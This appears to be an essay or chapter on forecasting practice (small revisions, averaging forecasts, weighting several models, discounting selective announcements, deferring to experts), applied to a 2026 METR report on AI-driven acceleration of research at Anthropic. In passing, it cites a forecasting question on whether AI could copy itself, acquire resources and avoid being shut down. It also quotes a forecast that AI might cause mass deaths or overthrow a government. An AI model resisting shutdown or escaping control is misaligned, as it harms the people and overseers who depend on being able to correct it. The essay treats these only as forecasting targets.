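The evidence on how often to revise a forecast is also correlational. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 of the tournament's questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the least accurate tended to restate their first answer or make rare, large changes. Much of the advantage of those who made small revisions came from better first forecasts, which needed less correction, so a poor forecaster would not gain much by copying the size of their revisions.

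Small revisions can add up to a large change of mind. Suppose a sceptic starts at 20% and receives ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. None moves her by more than five percentage points, but together they take her to 61%. A dogmatic sceptic might dismiss each one as too weak to matter and stay at 20%.

### Combining forecasts

Averaging forecasts from several people reliably improves accuracy, and part of the gain is a mathematical certainty. For any event,

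Brier score of the average forecast = average of the individual Brier scores − variance of the forecasts

If three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. Their average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than 0.31 by the variance of the three forecasts, 0.06. The best of the three did better than the average forecast, but nobody knew beforehand who that would be.

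The Good Judgment Project often did better still by moving the average further from 50%. Suppose two people start at 50% and each receives a separate clue with a likelihood ratio of 3. Both say 75%, and so does their average, but someone who had both clues would say 90%. If both received the same clue, 75% is already right. AI forecasters are often in this second situation, because they mostly read the same announcements and benchmark results. Averaging also can't remove an error that everybody shares, as when nearly all the forecasters of 2021 expected too little progress on MATH.

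None of this work tests whether people can recognise a new paradigm. The tournament's questions usually closed within months, and forecasters could draw on many comparable cases from political history. A forecaster judging a new AI method may wait years for an answer and have only a few precedents, which she may have chosen because they suit her view. Habits such as stating probabilities and looking for precedents probably help there too, but nobody has shown how much.

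### Looking for questions that would change minds

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran on whether AI would cause a human catastrophe. Eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing questions whose answers might change their minds by 2030.

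The concerned and sceptical participants ended almost as far apart as they began. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But their own estimates implied that answering even the best question would close only about a twentieth of it.

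This could mean that both sides were dogmatic, but it may also be because much of the disagreement concerned how quickly the world would change and how people would respond, which no test of an AI system in the next few years could settle. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to one of a broader set of very bad outcomes, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant.

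The project had no control group and few participants, all chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show whether adversarial collaboration works better than ordinary debate. It did require participants to say in advance how they would interpret a result, as Tetlock had asked his political experts to do, and a forecaster can do this alone.

### Working with several models of progress

The evidence supports starting from trend extrapolation, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat it. But a forecaster who assumes that a trend will continue has no way to notice when it changes. She can use base rates to decide how much to trust the trend. In a hypothetical set of 20 comparable past trends, ten continued at about the same rate, six slowed and four sped up. She could then keep three models in use, weighting steady progress at 50%, slower progress at 30% and faster progress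 at 20%.

For each model, she estimates the chance that AI will reach some milestone within two years. She also picks a result that she will know in six months and estimates how likely it is under each model.

| Model | Weight now | Chance of the milestone | Chance of the interim result | Weight if the result occurs | Weight if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 50% | 60% | 50% | 62.5% | 41.7% |
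| Trend slows | 30% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% | 45% |
| Trend accelerates | 20% | 95% | 60% | 30% | 13.3% |

Her forecast is the average of the milestone chances, weighted by her confidence in each model:

0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.2 × 95% = 53.5%

If the interim result occurs, Bayes' rule gives the new weights in the table. The forecast rises to about 67%, mainly because the result would have been surprising if progress were slowing. If it does not occur, the forecast falls to about 44%. (Both figures assume that the result tells her only which model is right. If it also brings the milestone closer, she should raise the milestone chances too.)

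Writing down both answers lets a forecaster check them against her present forecast. The interim result has a 40% chance overall, and 40% of 67 plus 60% of 44 is about 53, which matches. If the weighted average of her two answers differs from her present forecast, she has made a mistake somewhere. If she expects to become more confident whether or not the interim result occurs, she should be more confident already.

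Each model needs at least a little weight at the start, because no result can revive one that begins at zero.

### Discounting announcements

The example assumes that the forecaster will hear about the interim result whether or not it occurs. This is often untrue of company announcements. Suppose that when the result does not occur, the company has a 50% chance of finding another test on which its system looks equally impressive, and outsiders can't tell the difference. The chance of an impressive announcement is then 75% if the trend continues, 55% if it slows and 80% if it accelerates. Such an announcement should raise her forecast from 53.5% to only about 57%, instead of 67%. Selective reporting has made the increase about three-quarters smaller, even though the company has not lied.

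The source also matters because sincere people can misjudge what they report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to judge the risk of AI speeding up AI research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. A good reason for that doubt is METR's trial of programmers, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

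A forecaster should also count each result only once, however many articles repeat it and however many experts change their minds because of it.

### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an unusually detailed outside study of how fast an AI company is progressing. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal figures on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

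METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

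That interval does not include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on its benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models that the public could not use.

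METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not contributed to the acceleration. It was much less certain about the 80%, and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did little important research on its own.

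In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, since some work has to wait for experiments to finish or for scarce computing power.

METR listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints them in German. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects.

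### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would help competitors go faster and make the risks worse. That reason is plausible, but it also suits the company commercially, as he acknowledged.

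METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. An outsider should therefore count METR's overall judgement once, and not add to it by assuming that the hidden evidence was more dramatic than the rest. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, does take METR to be hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to publish.

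METR was only partly independent of Anthropic. It depended on Anthropic for access and said openly that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. These are reasons to treat the report as less than fully independent confirmation of what Anthropic had already said. They don't suggest that METR exaggerated, since a company preparing to sell shares might welcome evidence of rapid progress or fear the attention of regulators.

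Forecasters should decide in advance which indicator will count, because a threshold is of limited use if people can still argue about that after the results are in. An earlier dispute shows the problem. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

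### Who changed their forecasts

Several prominent forecasters substantially revised their forecasts after METR's report. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. The other forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, also came to expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported, according to thezvi.

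Lifland's three-year revision resembles the rare, large changes that Atanasov and colleagues found among poor forecasters, but it doesn't show by itself that he overreacted, because a median can exaggerate a change of mind. Suppose a forecaster gives a 42% chance that something will happen by the end of 2027 and another 6% for the following two years. Her median is 2030 or later. If she moves ten percentage points from later years to 2027, her median becomes 2027. Lifland's probabilities may not have had this shape. Forecasters can avoid the ambiguity by publishing their probability for each year.

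Later evidence supports a good argument that people overreacted. OpenAI soon published its own research, with more data than METR had been able to show. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its models' improvement on a similar measure, although its staff found AI very valuable. A general acceleration should show up at more than one leading company. Critics also pointed out that recent gains had come with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

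A forecaster could use the three models to weigh the two reports. Suppose she starts again at 53.5% and thinks a finding like METR's had a 20% chance if the trend was continuing, 10% if it was slowing and 60% if it was accelerating. She allows as much as 20% because a low starting rate or luck could have produced a similar figure. The finding raises her forecast to about 71%. If she then gives OpenAI's result chances of 50%, 40% and 25% in the same three cases, her forecast falls to about 66%. Another forecaster would choose different numbers, but if she gave METR's finding a lot of weight, she would have to give OpenAI's some.

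Other forecasts after the report went well beyond what METR had measured. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that AI would cause mass deaths or overthrow a government within six months. That forecast depends on further claims, including that the acceleration will continue, that it will extend to tasks that are hard to specify, and that people will fail to control the resulting systems. METR's figures are evidence mainly about the first. Mother Jones also reports that most people in the AI safety community still thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

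### Were they late?

The opposite criticism, from thezvi, is that many people should have made these revisions sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Thezvi also worries that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

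His complaint is correct for anyone who expected METR to confirm what the companies had said. Suppose a forecaster thought there was an 80% chance of confirmation, which would put her forecast at 70%, and a 20% chance of some other finding, which would put it at 45%. Her forecast should already have been 65%, the weighted average of the two, so confirmation should have raised it by only five points. A much larger jump would mean that her earlier forecast had not reflected what she expected METR to find.

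Not everyone had reason to expect confirmation. The companies making the claims had an interest in the outcome, and thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump. By his account, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Waiting for an outside check was reasonable for people who would have lowered their forecasts if METR had found nothing. It would have been dogmatic only if they had already decided to explain away whatever METR found.

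### Should outsiders defer to experts?

Anyone without access to Anthropic's data might reasonably object that this procedure is too difficult for them. They can't judge an index of benchmarks, and their likelihoods will be little better than guesses. Perhaps they should adopt the experts' forecast without adjusting it.

The case for deference is stronger than many independent-minded people assume. Suppose an outsider and a group of experts both make errors that are as often too high as too low. The outsider's typical error is *a*, the experts' is *b*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. The most accurate mixture of the two forecasts gives the outsider's own view a weight of

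*w* = (*b*² − *ρab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*)

If an outsider is typically wrong by 20 percentage points and the experts by 10, and their errors are uncorrelated, she should give her own view a weight of 20% when averaging it with theirs. Doing so would reduce the typical error only from 10 points to about 9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weight falls to zero. An outsider who learns about AI mainly from the experts will share many of their mistakes, so she may have nothing useful to add to their estimate.

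It is hard to find an expert forecast to defer to. At a conference that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported on, Tetlock complained that experts prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He thought high-status forecasters had little incentive to be more precise, since they risk their standing if they are wrong. An outsider who converts such a phrase into a number is making her own forecast.

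Experts also disagree, and people tend to defer to those they already agree with. Someone could cite the AAAI survey, in which most respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce general intelligence, or cite the AI Futures Project, and claim to be following the experts either way. News reports make this worse because they favour the most striking opinions. Choosing a group before seeing its answers and using the whole group's median is safer. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel is a reasonable choice because it includes people from different camps and gives numerical forecasts that can be scored.

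That panel has underestimated AI progress on some benchmarks, but climate technology experts and the experts who predicted the result of METR's programming trial erred in the other direction. A correction to the panel's forecasts should therefore be based on evidence from similar questions rather than be a fixed amount, and it should shrink if the panel's newer forecasts stop showing the same error.

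Outsiders have a better reason to depart from an expert forecast when it is out of date. A new result overtook the panel's forecast of METR's time horizon while the survey was still open. A reader in June who knew that the result had arrived after many of the experts answered could see that the figure should be higher, even if she knew no more about AI than they did. She could start from their median, ask how much more probable the result was under faster progress than under slower progress, and revise accordingly. If she didn't know enough to estimate that ratio, she could ask an expert, since it is usually easier to estimate than when AI will reach human-level ability.
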